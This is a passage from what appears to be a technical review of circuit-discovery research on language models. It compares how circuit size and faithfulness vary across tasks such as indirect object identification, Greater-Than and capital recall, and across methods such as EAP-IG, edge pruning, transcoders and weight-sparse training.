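When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, a faithfulness of 0.85 means keeping 70% of the clean logit difference, compared with about 85% when the corrupted prompt has a third name. Elimadi's 95% would mean keeping 90%. This may explain why two EAP-IG results appear to conflict. Elimadi's IOI circuit scores 0.87 with 1,000 edges, while the one in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, which uses a third name, scores only 0.73 with about 1,600. Elimadi's 0.87 converts to 0.74, so the two circuits perform about equally well. The conversion is approximate because swapped names also give the circuit stronger evidence for the wrong answer.

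Small changes to the metric also affect measured size. For Greater-Than, Bhaskar and colleagues consider only two-digit answers and don't count the start year as wrong. For a war that began in 1743, giving probability to "43" therefore lowers a circuit's score only by taking probability from other years. The usual probability difference does count "43" as wrong, and several heads in the hand-built circuit write the start year into the residual stream.

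### Which prompts represent the task

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. The IOI versions change the word order or the number of names, add a sentence, use the passive voice, or replace names with letters ("Person X and Person Y"). A transfer fails if the borrowed circuit scores lower than the circuit found on the test version, and the gap is larger than the choice of test prompts would be expected to produce.

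The researchers compared seven pairs of IOI versions in GPT-2 small using EAP-IG. Transfer worked in only one direction for six pairs and in neither direction for the seventh. The table shows some of these results alongside those from exact patching. Each cell lists the borrowed circuit's faithfulness first, then that of the test prompts' own circuit.

| Found on | Tested on | EAP-IG | Exact patching |
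|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John …, John" | "John and Mary …, John" | 0.52 / 0.85 | 0.54 / 0.94 |
| "John and Mary …, John" | "Mary and John …, John" | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.93 / 0.87 |
| two names | three names | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 1.06 |
| three names | two names | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
| names | letters | 0.56 / 0.83 | 0.62 / 0.90 |
| letters | names | 0.60 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.94 |
| two names | extra sentence about "Mary" | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.92 |
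| extra sentence about "Mary" | two names | 0.55 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 0.94 |

Word order alone can change how large a circuit must be to meet a target score. With EAP-IG and 5% of the edges, the circuit for prompts that begin with the repeated name scores 0.85, while the circuit for the opposite order scores 0.59. A researcher with a target of 0.85 would have to enlarge only the second circuit.

These failures seem to contradict Nainani and colleagues, who found that the circuit is reused. When they repeated the path patching on prompts with two or three occurrences of "Mary", they found the same 26 important heads and every edge of the original circuit. They had to add only 10 or 20 edges.

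Much of the conflict between the two studies disappears on the prompt version they share. The extra sentence in the 2026 study ("Mary was talking on the phone") repeats the recipient's name, as does the first of Nainani's variants. With exact patching, the circuit for the ordinary prompts works on this version, and vice versa. With EAP-IG, one direction appears to fail, probably because of a fault in its search.

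Nainani and colleagues did not test the other differences. They used no letter prompts, and they pooled both word orders when they traced the circuits. With exact patching, the letter and name circuits still fail on each other's prompts. One possible reason is that the letter prompts also repeat the word "Person", which gives the model another pattern to track. The two studies also use different criteria. Sharing the same heads is a weaker requirement than matching the model's behaviour with the same edges, and Nainani's original circuit doesn't match the model on the variants until the researchers add edges.

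If a task includes several such versions, a circuit that covers them all may need more edges than a circuit for any one of them, though comparing circuits at a fixed size can hide this. The 2026 study mixed IOI prompts with prompts where GPT-2 small has to continue a repeated list of names. The IOI circuit scored 0.24 on the list task, and the list circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, so neither could replace the other. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two scored 0.63 on both, about as well as each task's own circuit, also with 5% of the edges.

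Of the mixed circuit's edges, 39% are also found only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the list circuit and 27% in both. A budget of 5% evidently has room for two mechanisms, so a faithful circuit of that size may contain more than one. The mixed circuit's edges also depend on how common each kind of prompt is. The mixed circuit reached 88% of the IOI circuit's score when IOI prompts made up 30% of the mixture, and matched it at 40%. If one kind of prompt makes up only a few per cent of the mixture, the circuit could easily leave out edges needed for that kind.

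### How often GPT-2 small gets IOI right

The model's reported accuracy on IOI also depends on the prompts. Elimadi found that OpenAI's checkpoint ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.7% of ordinary prompts, close to the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported. The 2026 study of prompt versions gives these figures for the same model.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Letters instead of names | 99.8% |
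| Repeated name first | 99.6% |
| Recipient first | 98.8% |
| Passive ("John was given a drink by") | 94.8% |
| Extra sentence about the recipient | 68.4% |
| Three names | 60.8% |

The scoring seems to compare only the names in the prompt. The study doesn't define accuracy in detail, but when GPT-2 small has to recall which of two, three or five objects is in a given box, it scores 50.4%, 37.4% and 22.6%, close to what guessing among the listed objects would give. If names are scored the same way, accuracy is further above chance with three names (60.8% against 33%) than with two (68.4% against 50%). The 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* may reflect a stricter scoring rule.

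Some percentages aren't accuracies at all. Nainani and colleagues write that GPT-2 small prefers the right name about 89% of the time when "Mary" appears twice. This figure matches a conversion of the average logit difference:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.118}}\approx 0.89.$$

That is how strongly the model would favour "Mary" over "John" on a prompt with exactly the average logit difference. The share of prompts on which it ranks "Mary" higher can be lower, because large differences on some prompts raise the average. Wang and colleagues found a share of about 77% on similar prompts. The logit difference also depends on the order of the names. In Nainani's data, it is 2.83 when the recipient comes first and 1.20 when the repeated name does.

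The lowest figure comes from a different model, which Elimadi trained from scratch with the same design as GPT-2 small on 9.9 billion tokens. It preferred the right name on only 55.4% of ordinary prompts. It had hardly learned the task, so looking for its IOI circuit would make little sense. Low accuracy on harder prompts also complicates measuring circuits in GPT-2 small itself, because the average logit difference then combines successes with failures, and a circuit can match that average without matching the successes or the failures.

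### Chance and alternative circuits

Even with every choice fixed, another sample of prompts gives a somewhat different circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* split the prompts for one version of a task into two halves and found a circuit on each. The overlap was 0.58, so two circuits of equal size would share about 73% of their edges. Two random sets of edges of that size would have an overlap of only 0.026, so the circuits have a lot in common, but about a quarter of the edges in each depend on the sample.

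The faithfulness scores vary too. To measure this, the researchers repeatedly drew two new samples, with replacement, from the same 200 test prompts and compared the same circuit's score on both. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the limit that covered 95% of the differences ranged from 3.1 to 9.6 percentage points depending on the version, with a median of 5.9.

Where the curve is flat, an error of that size can change the edge count greatly. Elimadi's IOI scores, also from 200 prompts, rise by only four points between 1,000 and 8,000 edges. If they are similarly uncertain, the score in another sample could cross 90% almost anywhere in that range. The 95% result is somewhat more reliable, since the score jumps from 0.91 to 0.98 after 8,000 edges. The difference between the control and the robust models is more reliable than any single count, because all four adversarially trained models that passed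 Elimadi's checks needed fewer edges than the control at both 90% and 95%.

Faithfulness is more uncertain when the clean and corrupted scores are close, because calculating it involves dividing by the difference between them. In Qwen2.5, on a version of the box task that identifies boxes by colour, this difference was so small that faithfulness could vary by about 122 points. The researchers had to leave that comparison out.

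Randomness in the search seems to matter less, at least for Edge Pruning. When Bhaskar and colleagues started it from different random edge values, the circuits' sparsity and faithfulness were very consistent. But circuits of equal size and faithfulness may still have different edges. According to the summary in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) shows that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task.

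In IOI, backup heads can partly replace the name movers, so different sets of edges may pass the same faithfulness test. If two different sets of 400 edges both pass, then 400 edges are enough, but this doesn't show that the model uses only 400 or that it normally relies on the edges in either set. Only a completeness test could settle that.

### The same task in other models

Larger models tend to need a smaller share of their edges for a faithful circuit. The next table gives the faithfulness of EAP-IG circuits with 5% of the edges on the IOI prompts they were meant for.

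| IOI version | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Three names | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Extra sentence | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Letters | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Larger models' circuits contain many more edges. A model like Llama 3.1 has around a million edges, so a 5% circuit has about 50,000, compared with 1,600 in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 XL, Bian and colleagues compared IOI circuits with 30,000 to 70,000 edges and found that IBCircuit's had a higher logit difference than EAP's. Whether the IOI circuit grows or shrinks with model size therefore depends on whether it is measured in edges or as a percentage of the model's edges.

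The large absolute edge counts may partly reflect the search method. Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.9 million edges, to find circuits for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". When the prompt contained an instruction, a circuit with 1,041 edges answered 79% of the prompts correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt contained three solved examples instead, a circuit with 1,464 edges answered 87% correctly, compared with 89% for the full model. These tests check only the final answer, not how much higher the model scores it than other answers, so they are easier than most of the IOI tests. Still, a circuit in a model a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small can have about as many edges as some published IOI circuits in GPT-2 small.

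Training can change a circuit's edge count even when the architecture stays the same. When Elimadi continued training GPT-2 small on a different collection of web text, the IOI circuit needed 8,000 edges for 95% faithfulness instead of 16,000. These are adjacent sizes in the list tested, so the real gap may be small. Adversarial training reduced the number more, to 2,000, while accuracy on IOI hardly changed.

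The same training also reduced the Greater-Than circuit from 8,000 edges to 2,000 at 95%, but that result is harder to interpret because the smaller circuit reproduces a weaker preference for later years. The probability difference on the task was 0.67 in the control model and 0.44 in the robust model, so some of the missing edges may have supported an ability the robust model had partly lost.

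## Inside the components: neurons, features and weights

The edge and component counts so far treat each head or MLP as a single part. A circuit with few components can still be distributed, because the task may depend on thousands of smaller parts inside them. Each of the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 small MLP takes the whole residual stream as input. The standard graph has one edge from the first MLP to the second, but Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, count 2.3 million connections between them.

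A head is much smaller, but its 64 output channels can carry several signals at once. The S-inhibition heads in IOI pass on which name was repeated and where it first appeared. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* points out that a component can also do different jobs on different inputs. So counting a head as one part doesn't show how much of it a task uses.

### Pruning neurons and components together

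Haider and colleagues search for circuits at several levels of detail at once. They train masks much as Edge Pruning does, but for the model's parts instead of the edges between them. Each attention layer, MLP, head, attention channel, MLP neuron and MLP output channel in GPT-2 small has its own mask, for a total of about 55,000. Removing an MLP also removes its neurons. In their study, the method needs about 6 GB of memory, compared with 33 GB for Edge Pruning and 73 GB for EAP.

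The researchers tested IOI, Greater-Than and gendered pronouns ("So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" should be followed by "he"). The table shows what each circuit keeps. The weights are calculated from the sizes of heads and neurons, and the last row leaves out only the weights of removed MLP neurons.

| Kept in the circuit | IOI | Greater-Than | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 21 | 28 | 37 |
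| MLPs | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Heads and MLPs together | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| Equivalent share of edges | 3.3% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Attention channels | 907 | 1,701 | 1,702 |
| MLP neurons | 24,564 | 4,570 | 1,333 |
| Weights, whole components (millions) | 60.8 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| Weights, without removed neurons (millions) | 41.9 | 12.5 | 9.3 |

The summary table in the paper lists 12,300 active MLP neurons for IOI, but the layer-by-layer figures show that this is the number removed.

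The IOI and Greater-Than circuits both have 33 components, yet the IOI circuit has more than five times as many MLP neurons. The gendered-pronoun circuit has the most components and the fewest neurons. The order of the tasks by circuit size can therefore reverse when neurons are counted instead of components, even with the same model, method and circuits.

The Greater-Than circuit can lose about 70% of the neurons in its five MLPs, and the pronoun circuit about 86% of those in its three, but the IOI circuit can lose only a third. The pattern reverses for attention channels, where Greater-Than can lose 5% of the channels in its heads and IOI can lose 33%.

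The next table gives the cost in performance.

| Task | Full model's score | Circuit's score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.18 | 3.20 | 0.61 |
| Greater-Than | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.006 |
| Pronouns | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0.49 |

Pruning barely lowers the tasks' own scores. The Greater-Than score is lenient because it ignores years within ten of the start year. That probably explains why the full model gets only 0.37 here, and it also means a circuit could blur the jump in probability at the start year without losing much of its score. But the low KL divergence suggests that this circuit reproduces the model's whole distribution well.

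The IOI circuit doesn't match the model's output closely. Its divergence is close to the 0.69 that Bhaskar and colleagues give for choosing between the two names at random. On average, though, it favors the right name as strongly as the model does, so much of the mismatch must come from the probabilities of other words or from variation between prompts. A closer match would probably take more neurons, so the gap between the two tasks could be larger than the table shows.

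### Comparing the pruned circuits with the hand-built ones

Counting layers from 0, the pruned Greater-Than circuit has MLPs 0, 1, 8, 9 and 10. In the hand-built circuit, MLPs 8 to 11 compare the years, so the pruned circuit has all of these except MLP 11. MLPs 0 and 1 appear when the hand-built circuit is traced back to the input. The pruned circuit has three heads in layer 0, as many as the traced-back circuit. Its other heads are in layers 6 to 9, which also contain five of the hand-built circuit's seven heads.

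The IOI circuit fits less well. It has 11 heads in layer 0 and none in layers 1 to 8, so it lacks every S-inhibition, induction and previous-token head that Wang and colleagues found. (Haider and colleagues write that only one head remains in the first layer, but their total of 21 requires 11.)

The circuit can work without those heads because they still run, but with corrupted activations. If the corrupted prompts change the names but keep their order, the S-inhibition heads still supply the correct position signal, which is the stronger of their two signals. The circuit would then get much of its answer from components not counted as part of it.

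The IOI neurons are also spread evenly, with every MLP keeping between 61% and 80% of its neurons. The task may use most neurons a little, or the search may have failed to separate the useful ones from the rest. The penalty settings also affect the counts, since the researchers penalised whole MLPs much less than single neurons. They used the same settings for every task, so the comparison between tasks is more reliable than any one count.

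### Replacing neurons with features

Neurons can be hard to interpret because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the MLPs. This network has a much larger set of units, called features, and only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing.

A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to analyse the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the MLP input at its own layer but can write to the output of that MLP and every later one. The predicted output of MLP *i* is

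$$\hat y_i=\sum_{\ell\le i}W_{\ell\to i}\,a_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ lists the activations of the features in layer $\ell$, and $W_{\ell\to i}$ holds the vectors they write to MLP *i*'s output.

Goodfire trained one for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens of web text. It has 49,152 features per layer (16 for every neuron) and 589,824 in total. On average, 79 are active at once.

The researchers then traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten highest-scoring next tokens, they took the 16 features with the most influence, which gives at most 160 different features. They ran about 100 more prompts with other start years and measured how much each feature raised or lowered every possible answer. These are some of the features they picked out by hand:

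| Feature | Start years that activate it | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | no clear pattern | raises years after 12, especially after 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | raises years from about 10 to 30, lowers later ones |
| 349410 | 11 only | raises years around 11 |
| 402486 | below 27 | raises early years, lowers later ones |
| 399423 | odd years | raises even years, lowers odd ones |
| 475549 | mostly years ending in 1 | raises years ending in 2 |

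Some of these features are more general than the task. Feature 399423 also responds just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Feature 407684, which raises years after about 15, is also active before large prices, percentages and measurements. This fits the earlier finding that the hand-built circuit also works on prices.

No single feature compares the years. Like a neuron, a feature adds a fixed pattern whose size depends on its activation. Feature 425104 can therefore raise the score for 62 even when the start year is 90, and other features must correct this. Goodfire's researchers found this mix of features less clean than the neurons in the original study. Features such as 349410 look like entries in a lookup table, which supports the idea that at least part of the comparison is stored.

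### What the replacement loses

The features only roughly match the MLPs in the hand-built circuit, which uses MLPs 8 to 11. Goodfire places feature 425104 in layer 8, and if the numbering runs layer by layer, all nine features it describes in detail are in layers 7 to 9. The two results may still be consistent, because a feature in layer 8 can stand in for something that MLP 10 or 11 adds.

The match with the attention heads is even looser, because a cross-layer transcoder replaces only MLPs. The traced graph shows strong influence from the token "11" to the final position, the same route that the hand-built circuit's heads provide. But Goodfire didn't check which heads carry this influence, and examined features only at the final position.

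The transcoder also reproduces the MLP outputs only roughly, with a token accuracy of 59%. To trace a particular prompt, the researchers add the error back in so that the outputs are exactly right, but whatever the error contributes remains unexplained.

The number of features also depends on the prompt. Feature 461858 covers only nine start years, and Goodfire suspects that other prompts would reveal many similar features. A list of features for all 97 start years could be much longer than the list for 1711, but the number of components would stay the same.

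More basically, the transcoder may not describe the steps the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that a transcoder can replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same result. According to a post on the same research, common penalties for using many features can encourage this. It could affect Greater-Than because MLP 8 works mainly through the later MLPs. A feature that writes directly to all of them could hide that sequence and make the circuit look simpler.

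It isn't clear that features give smaller circuits than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct a model's activations.

### Splitting the weight matrices

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, divide the model's own weights into smaller units. They approximate a weight matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

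$$W\approx AB.$$

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form one unit, which reads from a few places and writes to a few others. The researchers can ablate each unit separately and measure a circuit's size by counting its units or its nonzero weights.

They tried this on a matrix in MLP 8 of GPT-2 small, using four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than. At equal performance, their circuits needed fewer nonzero weights than circuits made from transcoder features. As a check, they split the matrix exactly into units that read from and write to nearly everything, and circuits made from those units needed more connections. Dividing a component into smaller parts therefore doesn't make its circuit compact unless the parts also have few connections.

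In another experiment on Greater-Than, Yan and colleagues looked at six of the most important units in layers 6, 8 and 10. On ordinary text, four of the six responded mainly to numbers, quantities or measurements. The study is designed to compare methods and doesn't rank the tasks by size.

### Models trained with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained new models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

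A node in their circuits is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node corresponds to a row or column of a weight matrix. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to another, has three nodes and two edges.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that reached a target loss when all other nodes were fixed at their average activations. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Deleting the circuits severely damaged performance, so the models depended on them.

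One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the opening mark with the help of the first signal and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

This circuit consists of one MLP and one head in the units used for GPT-2, or 12 nodes and 9 edges in the finer units. Its two main neurons and two main attention channels have 41 edges in the whole model, so most of their connections are not used for this task.

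Understanding a circuit at this level also let the researchers predict the model's mistakes. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the whole context. Long lists should dilute the signal, and the full model did fail on them.

### How far the result applies

Two of the 20 tasks resemble IOI because the model must copy a name from earlier in the text. In one, it completes lines such as "self.x = x", and in the other it completes a swap of two variables. Unlike in IOI, the model doesn't have to reject a name for being repeated in either task. In the nesting task, the model compares a quantity with a threshold, a little like Greater-Than, but the threshold is fixed instead of coming from the prompt. None of the tasks requires the model to recall a stored fact such as a capital.

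The 16-fold difference applies to models trained this way and can't be used to shrink the circuits in GPT-2. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers haven't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with mappings between their activations at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. They call these results preliminary, and the dense model had only four layers and was not GPT-2.

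Yan and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model with 26.8 million nonzero weights and compared it with their own sparse version of GPT-2 small on Greater-Than and IOI. The two were broadly similar on Greater-Than. On IOI, removing the circuit found in the weight-sparse model hardly lowered the model's score, and sometimes raised it.

That model may never have learned IOI properly. It was trained on 2.9 billion tokens, and Elimadi's ordinary model was barely better than chance after 9.9 billion. If it hadn't learned the task, the ablation had little performance to remove, and the result doesn't show how large an IOI circuit would be in a weight-sparse model that had.

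### Small circuits that the model may not use

A 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, includes a simplified version of IOI with prompts of the form "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged". The model must choose "her" over "him" to match the first name, Rita. Weight-sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on this task.

However, the search also found circuits for behaviour the model didn't have. With the right answers changed to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, about 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

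Another 100 runs of the IOI search used prompts in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can pass this test by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. Many of the circuits appear to have done this, because they failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on the same-gender prompts, so it must have used another method.

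Finer units may make this problem worse because there are more combinations to search. A commenter on the post warns that in a very large graph, one can select ablations whose effects cancel in a way that produces the right answer. Haider and colleagues reduce the risk by training their masks to match both the model's output and the task's answer, but matching outputs doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same.

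The size of these circuits also depends on the ablation method and on how normalisation is handled. With mean ablation, the pronoun circuit needed about 100 nodes instead of 10. Circuits grew a lot when the normalisation layers could no longer amplify the weak signals left after pruning.

A small circuit may be incomplete even if the model uses it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 prompts from simple stories. Fourteen of these circuits retained at least 95% of the probability of the right word. But removing the circuit reduced that probability to a fifth or less for only 11 of the 16 prompts, so other parts of the model also contributed to some predictions.

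### Do finer units separate the three tasks?

None of the studies that split up components includes country-capital recall, so nobody has measured all three tasks in finer units. Haider and colleagues' results suggest that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits differ more in size when counted in MLP neurons than in components, but these results come from one method, and its IOI circuit is less faithful than its Greater-Than circuit.

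The number of neurons in the country-capital circuit would probably depend on how many countries the prompts cover, since different countries may activate different neurons in the same MLPs. A comparison with the other tasks would therefore need to fix both the number of countries and the faithfulness target.

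## Why some tasks need fewer parts than others

Some tasks may need fewer parts than others because an IOI circuit can copy any name, while a circuit that recalls capitals might have to grow as prompts cover more countries. Other possible reasons involve the corrupted prompts, weak performance, the choice of tasks and the units researchers count. Some of these could explain why published circuits are small in general. It is harder to explain why GPT-2 small needs far more edges to name a category than to recall a capital, since both answers come from its weights.

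### One operation or many facts

The steps of IOI are the same for any names, so a new name needs no new parts. In recall, however, the fact that Tirana is the capital of Albania doesn't help in finding the capital of France. If each fact had its own route through the model, the circuit would have to grow with the number of facts. Wang and colleagues say only that they chose IOI partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", so the claim that such an algorithm should also need few parts is an inference.

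A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose every prompt uses the same *S* edges, and each item (a name, a country or a word) also needs *p* private edges that no other item uses. The circuit for *n* items then has

$$N(n)=S+np$$

edges. In a real model, different items would probably have some of these edges in common. If each item's *p* edges are a random selection from a pool of *P*, the expected size is

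$$N(n)=S+P\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{p}{P}\right)^n\right].$$

The table uses *S* = 200, *p* = 5 for recall and *P* = 1,000.

| Toy task | 10 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, no private edges | 200 | 200 |
| Recall, private edges never overlap | 250 | 1,200 |
| Recall, private edges overlap by chance | 249 | 833 |

With 10 items, the three circuits are about the same size. With 200, recall needs four to six times as many edges as copying.

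The actual circuit for naming capitals doesn't match the recall rows. Hanna and colleagues' dataset has 190 examples, and their circuit has 300 edges. Even if each edge served only one country, there would be fewer than two per country. Five edges per country would come to 950 without overlap and more than 600 with it, before counting any shared edges. So by edge count, recalling capitals looks like one operation, although each capital is a separate fact.

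The hypernymy dataset has 198 prompts, so the number of items can't explain why its circuit is so much larger. The circuit may instead be larger because the items have less in common. Every capital prompt links a country to a city, and the MLPs may write all the cities in a format that the same heads can read. Hypernymy categories such as gems and vehicles are less alike, so they may need more separate routes. This explanation is a guess that Hanna and colleagues don't test.

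The search could also miss private edges because it averages each edge's score over all the prompts. An edge that adds 1 to the logit difference for a single country has an average effect of 0.1 with 10 countries but only 0.005 with 200. It would then rank below edges that help every country a little, and the search would probably leave it out. But if the circuit is 85% faithful, the omitted edges together account for at most 15% of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, averaged over the countries.

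*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) compared circuits of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Circuits for single IOI prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while one circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65%. This seems to contradict the toy model, in which a circuit for one prompt never needs more edges than a circuit for the dataset. The paper attributes the result to noisy gradients and to interactions between edges, which scoring each edge separately misses. Averaging over many prompts reduces the influence of edges that score highly only occasionally. For some prompts, a small circuit found on a paraphrase worked where the prompt's own circuit failed. Adding prompts can therefore improve the search while also adding facts, so a fair test has to separate these two effects.

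### Copying and recall in larger models

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) compares the two kinds of task more directly, by having models answer questions either from a passage in the prompt or from memory. When the answer is in the passage, a small set of attention heads is mostly responsible for the answer. Answering from memory takes more than 30 heads, spread over more than 15 layers, to reach a relatively high score. The MLPs also matter more for answering from memory in all three models studied. This is good evidence that recall can need more parts than copying.

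GPT-2 Medium shows the reverse, with 7 heads for capitals and 29 for IOI. The 29 depends partly on a cut-off, but the difference also makes sense, since only three of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit normally copy "Mary" to the output. Choosing between two similar names may take more heads than copying the chosen one. A question about a passage may require less of this choosing if the passage has only one plausible answer.

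Tasks that rely on information in the prompt don't always have small circuits either. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Its final circuit has 189 heads, which the paper describes as a departure from a sparse circuit. On prompts with symbols as labels, the margin in favor of the right answer was 0.89 with these heads alone, compared with 0.55 for the intact model and −0.64 for a random set of heads.

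Recalling memorised text, however, can take a very small circuit. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports circuits of 141 and 14 edges, both at least 85% faithful, for two tasks about text that a model had memorised word for word. The researchers were sceptical of the 14-edge circuit, and it did poorly on the other task. The 141-edge circuit has better support, because corrupting it with prompts from the other task cut the model's accuracy on the memorised token from 97% to 12%. Whether the answer comes from the prompt or from the weights therefore does not reliably predict a circuit's size.

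### What the corrupted prompt cancels

Patching excludes from the circuit any work the model does for both the clean and corrupted prompts. In country-capital recall, that includes processing the grammar and identifying the kind of place the prompt calls for.

Wang and colleagues ablated heads using average activations instead of activations from corrupted prompts. To preserve the heads' grammatical information, they averaged only over prompts with the same template, since the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. The 26 heads in their indirect object identification circuit therefore explain how the model picks a name, given that most of the sentence has already been processed.

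The position of the changed word also affects how many parts a task needs. Everything GPT-2 computes before that word is identical in both runs, so the circuit doesn't need to include it. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave", the changed name is the second "John", so the processing of the nine tokens before it can be left out. In Greater-Than, the same is true for the first seven of the twelve tokens. In "Albania, whose capital" and "diamonds, and other", the first word changes, so there is no earlier processing to leave out.

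The IOI circuit is larger than the capitals circuit, but if cancellation determined circuit size, IOI would have one of the smallest circuits and capitals one of the largest. Cancellation can't easily explain the gap between hypernymy and capitals either, since both tasks have a short, fixed template and a change at the start. However, the corrupted hypernymy prompt may cancel less of the model's information about the word, because diamonds and cars are different kinds of thing, while Albania and Brazil are both countries. This is also an inference from the prompts and would need to be tested.

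### Circuits for single prompts

A method that needs no corrupted prompt gives a partial check. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a circuit from a single run of the model. They ask why each important head attends where it does. Before the softmax, a head's attention score from a position *d* to a position *s* is

$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s=\sum_k (x_d\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_s),$$

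where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two positions and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. The right-hand side splits Ω into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. The method, ACC++, then works as follows:

1. Choose a head that directly affects the answer, and a pair of tokens it attends between.
2. Split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output along the head's directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a possible signal.
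3. Rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
4. Remove the highest-ranked signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges.
5. Repeat the procedure for the heads that sent these signals.

The threshold is *k*/*d*, where *d* is the number of tokens the head can attend to. The main IOI experiments use *k* = 2.5, so the threshold for a head that can attend to 10 tokens is 0.25. A lower *k* gives a larger circuit.

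These are the average circuit sizes per prompt in GPT-2 small, along with those from an earlier version of the method called ACC.

| Task | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Greater-Than | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Gendered pronouns | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |

The circuits are small even though no corrupted prompt cancels anything, which suggests cancellation isn't the only reason circuits are compact. IOI again needs more edges than Greater-Than, but with ACC the two needed nearly the same number, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the method.

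The sizes aren't comparable with those from EAP-IG. ACC has 205 nodes for IOI, more than the model's 156 components, so it must count some components more than once. ACC++ also doesn't trace what made an MLP write a signal, which matters most for Greater-Than, where MLPs compare the years. The search starts from the answer and follows attention, so it includes general processing of the sentence only if that processing affects where a traced head attends. It may therefore leave out grammar and topic.

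Sentence structure does have some effect on the IOI circuits, however. When Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by similarity, those in GPT-2 small split cleanly into two groups according to which name came first. Name mover 9.9 belongs to both groups but receives different signals in each. If the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark that name with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". If the recipient comes first, that signal would pick the wrong name, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are suggestive at best. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence instead.

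*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found little overlap between circuits for different templates of IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Since a task has endlessly many templates, the paper concludes that a comprehensive circuit for it may be impossible to find. If so, a circuit found with a fixed template looks smaller than a circuit for the task as people normally understand it.

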